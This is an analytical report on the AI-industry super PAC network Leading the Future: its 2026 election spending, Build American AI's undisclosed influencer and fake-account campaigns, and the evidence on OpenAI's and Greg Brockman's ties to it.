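Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. One, from Think Big, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one of them used a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors and built to destroy Bores. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. gave the ad a basis for the megadonor claim.

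Bores lost on June 23. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11.

Leading the Future's main target, Bores, lost, but its money probably didn't decide the race. Lasher was expected to win, with endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. But little-known candidates often poll badly early and gain support as voters learn who they are, so Bores might have risen without the attacks. Still, the attacks brought him national attention and gave Public First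 a reason to spend millions on him. As early as November 2025, he had thanked the super PAC for raising the issue of AI regulation.

The defeat also did little to advance the policy Leading the Future wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

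Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, suggested that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians, and that Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. If he is right, who holds the Manhattan seat matters less than how many legislators elsewhere decided not to write a bill. Those decisions aren't public, so the spending could have deterred legislators without anyone being able to measure the effect. But the visible evidence suggests that it didn't. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, won his state Senate race after openly attacking AI super PAC money.

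Brockman later expressed unease about the campaign against Bores. The network pools its money, so nobody can say which ads he and Anna paid for, but a third of what it spent against Bores would be about $2.7 million.

### Build American AI's advertising

Build American AI began in October 2025 as the network's arm for pressing Congress to preempt state AI laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot that would run issue ads while the super PACs worked on elections. Earlier that year, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported, but the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. OpenAI changed its position on state laws in 2026.

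On November 24, 2025, the network started a $10 million campaign to revive the idea of a national approach to AI that would override state laws. It planned television, digital and social media ads and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, according to Newsio (2025). Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. Gizmodo listed New York's RAISE Act among the state laws the campaign threatened. A year later, New York was registering developers under that law, so the campaign had not obtained the override.

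Build American AI cited its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters as evidence of public demand. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reported that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. The ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the United States "beat China" in AI and keep jobs at home. Brad Carson, co-leader of Public First Action, called the list "vaporware."

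These were mostly real people who had agreed with a real message, and advocacy groups of every kind recruit this way. But filling in a web form takes little conviction, and some of the ads were vague about what the signature was for. One read "Congress must act now," which a supporter of strict AI rules could have signed. Transformer found that the network had never set out in detail what its national standard should contain. The group's template letter to legislators did ask them to "clear away unnecessary regulations."

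In the spring of 2026 the nonprofit was also paying for messages that did not look like advertising. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, revealed the campaign in WIRED after an agency made her the offer. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her that it aimed to shift public debate subtly. Critics objected above all to the secrecy. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accused the group of using undisclosed ads and courting "left-of-center" influencers. That would be astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Viewers could not judge how far to trust the message without knowing that someone had paid for it, even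 if China's progress in AI is arguably a real policy concern.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had found a related case a week earlier. Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry, according to Obsolete. Leading the Future said it had not known about the platform and had ended the contract of an outside vendor that appeared to have used the platform without permission.

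Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that posed as opponents. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer," pretended to be one of those people and posted violent rhetoric. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, one of its posts showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911." People associated with the super PAC had publicly blamed that kind of language for attacks on Altman.

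The allegation about the "John Doomer" account is the most serious of these, because a fake extremist makes the sponsor's critics look dangerous, whereas a paid influencer exaggerates how many people agree with the sponsor. The network's statement about an unauthorized vendor came before this report and concerned the AI journalists, so it does not explain the accounts. A link to Build American AI also would not show whether its leaders approved the posts or a contractor wrote them without asking, and the super PACs' donors may have known even less than those leaders.

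### Payments through two Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them, but the reports from Think Big and American Mission contain little information. Almost all the money went to two limited liability companies, Lantern Production Consultants for Think Big and Summit Ridge Media Group for American Mission. Both were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses.

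The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about this in May 2026. By then Think Big had sent Lantern 96.8 percent of its spending and American Mission had sent Summit Ridge 94.4 percent. The amounts later grew to $21.3 million and $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept. (The $21.3 million that went through Lantern happens to match the two networks' combined spending on the Bores race, but it is a different sum.)

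The Campaign Legal Center argues in its complaint that these two companies are not ordinary vendors. Political committees often hire a media firm that then pays others to film ads and buy airtime, so payments to one large vendor are not suspicious in themselves. But neither company has a website, and Summit Ridge's only other known client is a Florida political committee that Leading the Future also funds. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television ads, text messages, consulting, website services and even banking fees. The center argues that if the companies are merely extensions of the super PACs, the law requires the super PACs to name the firms that did the work.

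Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal, and no authority has found otherwise. The FEC still lacked a quorum in late October, so it could not investigate. Although the Brockmans' gifts are on the record, the arrangement hides the consultants, pollsters and ad makers paid with that money and makes it harder to trace the campaigns to the people who designed them.

### The general election

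The network spent much less after June. Leading the Future and Public First had put $50.7 million into primaries. When Sledge published the analysis on October 29, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it on competitive races, and still had $34 million in the bank. Public First had spent just $1.1 million.

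Rick Claypool of Public Citizen gave Sledge one explanation, that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio fits that view, with about three-quarters saying that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. The poll warrants some caution because Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, commissioned it, and respondents may not remember the question when they vote.

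Another, more ordinary reason to prefer primaries is that fewer people vote in them, so the same ad budget has more effect, and in a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress. An industry that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid the races that determine which party controls the House or Senate. That would explain why the network planned to spend little in November, but not why it kept so much of its money. It launched with promises of about $100 million, put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

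The results of November 3 were bad for the network in the close races that Sataua and White followed.

| Race | Candidate the network supported | Its spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
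| Florida, 25th House district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

South Carolina was by far the most expensive of these, and the AI money became an issue there. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." But the network's support did not necessarily cost Graham the seat. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans lost in places where Leading the Future had spent nothing. The network was bound to do poorly in that election because nearly two-thirds of its supportive spending went to Republicans.

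Headlines about the industry's losses often combine AI with crypto, which makes the AI figures look larger than they were. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses for the industries' side in the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million. AI super PACs spent about $79 million, a little under half of which came from Leading the Future. Crypto groups alone were responsible for the largest loss, having spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, a race he won. Several of the AI losses, including those in the Maine and Michigan Senate races, belonged to Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group.

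Public First's record was mixed too. In Florida, it spent $857,000 supporting Moskowitz's Republican opponent, who lost. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent, who was defeated. Even so, it called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Before the vote, a Public First spokesman had said that Leading the Future's biggest backers were walking away from it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

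Leading the Future describes its aims in milder terms than its critics do. After Bores's defeat, Vlasto did not claim credit, but said the network would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." For that purpose, a member from a safe district is as useful as one from a close race, since each has one vote on a federal AI law. Most of the candidates the network supported were favorites, so it will know many members of the new Congress. Critics can reply that those members owe it little because they would have won without its help. The first serious vote on preemption will be a better test of the network's influence than its win rate.

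## What OpenAI said on June 1, 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future. OpenAI answered in a blog post on June 1, listing only the company as author. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff that day.

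In the post, OpenAI denied making several kinds of political donations and said the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal. The denials are mostly accurate where outsiders can check them, but some are narrower than they first appear.

### Earlier statements

OpenAI had distinguished its leaders' donations from its own before. In December 2024, the Associated Press (2024) reported that Altman was planning a personal donation of $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it.

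The fullest account of OpenAI's policy came in February 2026, the week Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. Lehane told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations. His reason, Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, was that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, so it was not contributing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits. This was broader than OpenAI's June post, which did not mention nonprofits.

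On May 28, Brockman rejected claims that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money had come from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Around the same time, an OpenAI spokesperson went further, saying the company had "not provided funding or any support to" the super PAC or Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. "Any support" is a strong phrase, since Lehane acknowledges that the super PAC's founders consulted him. The June 1 post does not make such a broad denial.

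### No donations and no PAC

OpenAI said on June 1 that it had given nothing to super PACs, political candidates or campaigns, and that it had no employee-funded PAC. Consistent with that statement, FEC filings list no gift from OpenAI to the super PAC Leading the Future.

The law already required part of what OpenAI said about candidates. Federal law bars corporations from giving to federal candidates, and the ban on contributions by federal contractors probably kept at least one OpenAI company from giving to super PACs too. But some states let corporations give to state candidates, so OpenAI did rule out some donations it could legally have made. It also chose not to set up an employee-funded PAC, which many large companies have.

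These statements all describe OpenAI's past conduct. The company promised only to be transparent if its approach changed, so it could start giving to super PACs without breaking that promise, as long as it disclosed the donations.

The most important omission is nonprofits, whose donors can stay anonymous. An OpenAI spokesperson has since told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to the nonprofit Build American AI or been involved with it. Leading the Future's spokesman said that none of the super PAC's affiliates had ever received OpenAI funding. Outsiders can't verify either statement. The one about the Brockmans also covers only direct gifts, and the super PAC they funded can pass money to Build American AI.

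OpenAI wrote that it would keep arguing for its policies "directly, transparently, and in our own name." It did not deny lobbying, and has no reason to. Its recent conduct in California is a fair test of whether it lobbies that way.

### The California committee

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill meant to protect children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative on the issue. On December 5, a representative of OpenAI filed a competing one, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*.

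The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. The combined measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have required AI companies to check users' ages and would have banned targeted advertising to children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

The name of the committee promoting the measure begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI," according to OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing that an OpenAI representative signed under penalty of perjury on January 22. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* describes the coalition as a political action committee whose only funder, as of April 2026, was OpenAI, which had pledged $10 million to the effort. The amount OpenAI actually paid may differ from its pledge.

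Whether this contradicts the June post depends on how one reads the post. A committee for a state ballot measure is not a super PAC in the usual sense, and "political candidates or campaigns" could mean only campaigns for office. But OpenAI also wrote that many technology companies had started employee-funded PACs or were funding existing PACs to shape the public narrative around AI, and that it had not. That is hard to reconcile with paying for a political committee that campaigned on AI. OpenAI could reply that it helped create this committee and so was not funding an "existing" one, which would make the statement literally true but leave most readers with the wrong impression.

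The February memo fits the California spending better. If OpenAI avoids giving to outside groups because it wants control, sponsoring its own committee makes sense. The company seems to have been avoiding only political organizations run by other people.

The coalition also didn't mention its sponsor, OpenAI, in its website's marketing or in its messages asking child-safety groups for support, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarizes an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. Some groups signed on without knowing who was paying. One nonprofit leader described the discovery as "a very grimy feeling." At least two groups withdrew after learning of OpenAI's role, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*.

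OpenAI had publicly announced its partnership with Common Sense Media, and the committee's registered title included OpenAI's name, so a careful person who looked could have found the connection. But OpenAI wrote in June that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent," and by that standard the coalition should have named OpenAI in its emails.

In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child-safety and civil society organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. The sponsors later put the initiative on hold while they negotiated with lawmakers, according to Wikipedia.

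### What "personal capacity" covers

OpenAI wrote that employees who donate to political groups or advise them speak for themselves. It said any engagement the Brockmans had with Leading the Future was in a personal capacity, citing what the couple had "stated before" and offering no separate evidence.

The post does not mention MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, although the Brockmans' gift to it had helped set off the boycott. The sentence about the couple is only about Leading the Future. The general statement about employees would cover Greg Brockman's half of the MAGA Inc. gift. OpenAI did not address what that gift meant for a company that sells to the federal government.

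The reference to advice matters because Lehane's job at OpenAI is to give political advice. It is not obvious how he could advise a new political network on AI as a private citizen. OpenAI did not mention his part in setting up Leading the Future, so someone who read only the post might think the Brockmans' money was the only connection between the company and the group.

OpenAI also denied directing the super PAC or having "visibility into their operations." The denial is in the present tense, so it leaves open what OpenAI staff did when the network was starting. It also leaves open whether the group takes OpenAI's wishes into account without being told to, as can happen when an organization wants another check from a large donor.

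"Visibility" is also an odd word for a company whose president was one of the group's main donors. Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, Stan reported. He could have formed that opinion from the news, without inside information. But if he did have inside information, OpenAI's denial would be true only if the company does not count what its president knows as its own knowledge.

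### Who speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI was most emphatic in the post that no outside political group speaks for it or represents its views. In saying so, OpenAI denied that Leading the Future has authority to speak for it, but not that the two want many of the same things or that OpenAI would benefit if the super PAC's candidates won.

Some employees found this the most useful part of the post. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, said staff could now show the post to congressional aides, according to Transformer. His comment suggests that people in Congress had been treating the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's, or at least that he thought they might.

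Jain also read the post as criticism of Leading the Future's tactics, which is the natural reading in context. OpenAI wrote that groups should not use methods such as astroturfing, but it accused nobody by name and did not call on the Brockmans to withdraw their support. Within days, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind the fake accounts on X.

### How people received the post

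Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. But he called the statement "just a small step" and added that people might "rightly be skeptical" (Business Insider, *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations*, 2026).

The reaction outside OpenAI was harsher. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. The project's executive director, Sacha Haworth, called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin," arguing that OpenAI's political strategist came up with the super PAC and OpenAI's president funded it.

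OpenAI's post made no claim about the group's origins, so the accusation of lying goes too far, at least on that point. Transformer more accurately complained that the company had left out Lehane's role and how some of the network's own staff described its relationship with OpenAI.

Altman added his own statement that week, when he also visited Capitol Hill. He said he had no plans to put money into the 2026 midterms, according to Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026). This was his intention for his own money, not a company rule. It required little change from him, since his reported federal gifts in 2025 were small. Gizmodo found that the largest were $7,000 to a committee supporting Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia.

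Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. a week before Trump's second inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. Neither Altman's remark about the midterms nor OpenAI's post covers that gift.

### Can a company president give as a private person?

Legally, the donations are separate from OpenAI. The Brockmans gave their own money in their own names, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI supplied or repaid it. People dispute whether the public should also treat the donations as separate, given that Brockman himself has cited OpenAI's mission to explain them.

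A person's reasons for donating do not determine whose donation it is. A doctor might support a candidate because of what she has seen in her hospital, but the donation would still be hers, not the hospital's. Brockman presumably helped found OpenAI because he already believed AI could benefit everyone, and the same belief could lead him to give to a super PAC whether or not the company wanted him to.

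Donations by OpenAI employees on the other side strengthen this argument. In July, a group of these employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. Sneha Revanur, founder of the AI policy group Encode, told Inc. (2026) that such donations suggested OpenAI staff felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders." The employees in the group were also drawing on what they had learned at work. If OpenAI had to answer for every gift that an employee linked to its mission, it would have to answer for theirs, and it might respond by restricting all employees' political activity.

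But Brockman helps decide what OpenAI does, so a politician who opposes a group he funds may reasonably worry about annoying the company. His wealth also depends heavily on OpenAI's success, so he and the company would benefit from many of the same laws. A researcher who gives a few thousand dollars to the other side has less influence and probably less at stake.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the industry's political money as a single effort, counting more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors together. That total is a sensible measure of the pressure on politicians, who may not care which account a check came from, but it is little help in identifying who decided to write the check. The report names OpenAI among the developers and individuals who "collectively" gave this money, but a combined total is not evidence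 of a corporate gift and does not refute OpenAI's denial.

*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. If Brockman's position makes his gift OpenAI's business, then Amodei's gift is Anthropic's business too. But Anthropic openly funds an affiliated nonprofit, so it has little reason to insist that Amodei's gift is unrelated to its own politics. OpenAI was asking people to believe that its president was funding a group that did not represent the company.

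That can be true, but a disclaimer alone is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI taking positions that Leading the Future opposed, or keeping its political staff out of Brockman's giving. OpenAI has done the first to some extent. In the spring it dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315, while Build American AI was objecting to mandatory outside audits in an Illinois bill. Its record on the second is worse, because Lehane told WIRED he had generally consulted with Brockman on his political giving.

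The gifts were therefore private in that the Brockmans paid for them and had every right to make them. But they were still connected to OpenAI, because Brockman's job gave them much of their political meaning. The company could not change that by stating that he had acted alone.

### OpenAI's practice since June

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its rules on political giving after the June 1 post. Ten days later, Brockman told staff that Leading the Future had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. This was his decision about his own money, and OpenAI announced no new limits on what its executives may fund. When WIRED asked about Leading the Future in July, a spokesperson referred the magazine to the June 1 post.

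OpenAI has continued to lobby, sometimes openly. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom on its own letterhead to support SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children's safety. The company said the bill built on protections it had "long supported," although its lobbyists had fought the bill that Newsom vetoed the year before. Still, the letter showed who had sent it, unlike the coalition's emails that spring.

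## What ties OpenAI to Leading the Future

Critics who describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC may mean that the company paid for it, helped plan it, or has influence over it now. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a strategist can design a political group without donating to it, a donor can give money and have no further contact with the group, and a group can follow the wishes of a company that doesn't fund it.

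The strength of the evidence for the three claims also varies widely. OpenAI admits that the people setting up the network consulted its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. The claim that OpenAI paid depends almost entirely on one text message. The claim of influence is the hardest to judge, because the people who would know whether it is true deny it.

### Lehane's part in the planning

Lehane had done this kind of work before. He served in the Clinton White House, fought housing rules for Airbnb and set up Fairshake. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane helped Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Lehane joined the company in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August. He also sits on the board of Coinbase, a crypto company that was a major contributor to Fairshake.

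In 2025, Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly AI policies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Obsolete. Transformer reported that Lehane was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan affiliates and its nonprofit, Build American AI.

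An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" but said he has no current involvement. The Revolving Door Project sees a contradiction between the Journal's reporting and OpenAI's June 1 post, but the post's denials were about the present. The spokesperson's claim that OpenAI had never "been involved with" Build American AI is harder to reconcile with the reporting. If Lehane advised on creating that nonprofit, the claim is true only if he did so in a personal capacity or if advising a group doesn't count as being involved with it.

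None of these accounts describes what Lehane advised. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network his "brainchild," which goes further than the reporting. The network resembles Fairshake, but its founders could have copied that model without him, since Josh Vlasto and Andreessen Horowitz had also been part of Fairshake. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote on X that, as he understood it, the network would not exist in its current form without Lehane and Lehane could still shut it down. He asked people to correct him if he was wrong. Obsolete points out that nobody corrected him, but most posts on X go unanswered, especially when a company's lawyers might later have to defend the reply.

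Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says Lehane and Vlasto worked closely together on Fairshake, which makes the story plausible. But Calvin is not a neutral source, because OpenAI subpoenaed him during its legal fight with Elon Musk and he accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI and Leading the Future flatly denied other claims for the same article, so the lack of a denial here is somewhat more informative than an ordinary "no comment." It doesn't confirm the claim, though, and Transformer does not quote anyone who saw Lehane make the choice.

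Accounts differ on whether Lehane kept advising the network after its launch. He told WIRED that he was "not involved" in its daily work or its decisions, had given it no feedback since it launched, and wanted it to be an "independent outside thing." He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics." But according to Lapowsky, The Information had reported that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. Both accounts could be right if The Information was describing the weeks around the launch, but not if it was describing early 2026.

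Lehane acknowledges having advised Brockman on his political spending "in a very general way." Brockman could therefore have passed Lehane's opinions on to Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who run the network, without Lehane contacting either of them. There is no public evidence that this happened.

The emails, messages and calendars of these four men would settle most of the questions about advice, including who proposed Vlasto and whether Lehane's contact with the network ended in August 2025. The network's FEC filings are unlikely to help because they cover money, not informal conversations.

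### The Leamer messages

The evidence that OpenAI paid comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. In a text message to Transformer on May 3, 2026, he wrote that "for this project I'm funded by four separate entities" and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Transformer prints an ellipsis between the two phrases, which may mark omitted words or be Leamer's own. Leamer sent the message four weeks before OpenAI's June 1 post, but Obsolete dates it to June, which would make it look like a rebuttal of that post.

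Transformer later asked Leamer how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work. He replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with "Zac and Josh," who run Leading the Future, "which funds my crew." He did not mention OpenAI or Lehane in this second message.

In the line under its headline, Transformer combines the two messages and reports that one of the super PAC's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say." Leamer never wrote that OpenAI had a say. He listed OpenAI among his funders in the first message and wrote in the second that all the corporate funders had a say. Transformer's inference is reasonable, but he may have had different funders in mind the second time. He also described his funding differently, writing first that four entities funded his project and later that Leading the Future did. Both accounts can be true if the four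 entities gave to Leading the Future and it passed the money on.

Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said that no part of the network, including the nonprofit, had ever received funding from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. OpenAI had already told WIRED in May that it did not fund or support either group and had no corporate affiliation with them.

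These denials are broad enough to leave little room for a technicality. They are stronger than another statement WIRED attributed to Lehane, that OpenAI does not "directly" fund any super PACs. Obsolete found the word "directly" suspicious. But neither organization explained why the head of Build American AI had named OpenAI as a funder, and Leamer does not appear to have publicly corrected or explained his messages since.

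### Whose money Leamer may have meant

Leamer may have meant that OpenAI itself had paid, used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman's money, or been wrong about who his funders were.

Any money OpenAI gave probably did not go to the super PACs. Neither Leading the Future's report for 2025 nor Citation Needed's list of later donors names anyone who looks like a front for OpenAI. Nearly all of the money came from well-known people and firms, rather than the obscure intermediaries a company could use to hide a donation.

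Build American AI, whose donors are secret, is harder to rule out. It seems to have had a lot of outside money by the end of 2025. Leading the Future paid out $11.04 million that year, including $10 million to other political committees, which matches the $5 million each that Think Big and American Mission received. That left about $1 million for everything else, including running costs. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future also gave Build American AI $5 million, but the total in its filing is too small to include that.

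Yet the network claimed to have $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, counting its nonprofit side. The groups that report to the FEC had only $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). If the network's figure was accurate, the other $20 million was presumably in Build American AI, and nearly all of it must have come from someone other than Leading the Future. Leamer's remark that Leading the Future "funds my crew" therefore can't fully describe the nonprofit's funding in 2025. It could be true of 2026, when the super PAC had more money to pass on, or he could have been using "LTF" to mean everything that Moffatt and Vlasto run.

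So somebody outside the super PACs was probably funding Build American AI. The public filings can't rule out OpenAI or any other company, but there are good reasons to doubt that it was OpenAI. If OpenAI had secretly given money, both organizations' statements to Transformer would be false, and so would OpenAI's statement to WIRED and Lehane's February memo, which told OpenAI's staff that the company was not contributing to 501(c)(4) groups. People in at least two organizations would know about the payment, and some OpenAI employees were already angry about the network. OpenAI would have been taking a large risk to supply money that the network could get from other donors.

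The shorthand explanation fits the evidence better. People who follow political money often identify donors by their employers. Citation Needed does this in its tracker, which lists four "related companies" for the network. One is OpenAI, which it credits with $25 million, the same amount the Brockmans gave. The other three correspond to Andreessen Horowitz, Lonsdale's company and Perplexity. Leamer also described four companies, including OpenAI. The match could be a coincidence, because the tracker leaves the investor Ron Conway off that list, and counting him would make five. But the tracker shows how easily someone can attribute the Brockmans' personal gifts to OpenAI, even if the company gave nothing.

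This reading also fits OpenAI's statement that the Brockmans never gave to Build American AI, because their money could have reached Leamer through Leading the Future. The main objection is that Leamer, who runs a political nonprofit and was writing to a reporter who covers AI policy, should have known that the difference between OpenAI and its president mattered. Still, people write text messages quickly, and the question was less heated in May than after the June 1 post.

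Leamer may also have been honestly mistaken that OpenAI was paying. His second message gives this some support, because he wrote that the funders dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, not with him. But the executive director of a nonprofit would normally know who gives it large sums, so he is more likely to have been mistaken about the super PAC's donors than about his own nonprofit's.

If Leamer was using shorthand or was mistaken, OpenAI would have paid nothing, but the two explanations have different implications for its influence. If he thought of OpenAI as a funder, he might have tried to please it, even if the money came from someone else. A denial that OpenAI gave money doesn't address that possibility.

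Build American AI's donor records would settle whether OpenAI gave it money. Its annual return to the Internal Revenue Service will show the public how much it raised, but not from whom. Subtracting Leading the Future's reported payments to the group from that total would show how much came from other sources. OpenAI could also publish a full list of its payments to political and advocacy groups, including nonprofits. AI companies can disclose such payments, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action.

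### The Illinois bills and the shift on state laws

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and the network both became friendlier to state AI laws. OpenAI had disappointed some of its employees by supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It then stopped supporting that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028. OpenAI suggested that SB 315 could set the standard for a federal law, along with New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states would pass similar laws first and Congress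 would adopt the result.

Build American AI endorsed SB 315 on May 28, shortly after OpenAI did. The legislature had already passed the bill, and the governor signed it in July. In its endorsement, the group objected to the audit requirement. According to Gizmodo, it said outside audits would be important if professionals carried them out properly, but could become "politicized or ineffective" if officials without enough AI expertise controlled them. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who co-wrote it.

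This was a large change from November 2025, when the network was campaigning for a national law to override state rules. It also seems to have gone against the preferences of the network's largest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has long argued against state AI laws. Another group the firm backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. If the largest donors simply set Leading the Future's policy, it should have opposed both bills too.

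The best evidence in this episode for OpenAI's influence is that the network moved soon after OpenAI and in the same direction, even though this took it away from Andreessen Horowitz. The network also still had a reason to please Brockman, OpenAI's president, in May, because he had not yet told staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million of his pledge. A donor in that position doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the people running the group know how much money they are waiting for.

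But the network could have reached the same position without any pressure from OpenAI. Fighting SB 315 after it had passed would have achieved little, and the network gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. The RAISE Act was already law. According to Lapowsky, Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill that Bores and his colleagues passed dramatically rewritten to resemble California's SB 53 before she signed it in December. Lehane publicly praised her for bringing the two laws into line. The network had complained mainly about a patchwork of different rules, so similar laws in two large states were easier for it to accept than conflicting ones. The network and OpenAI both wanted predictable rules, so each could have reached that conclusion on its own.

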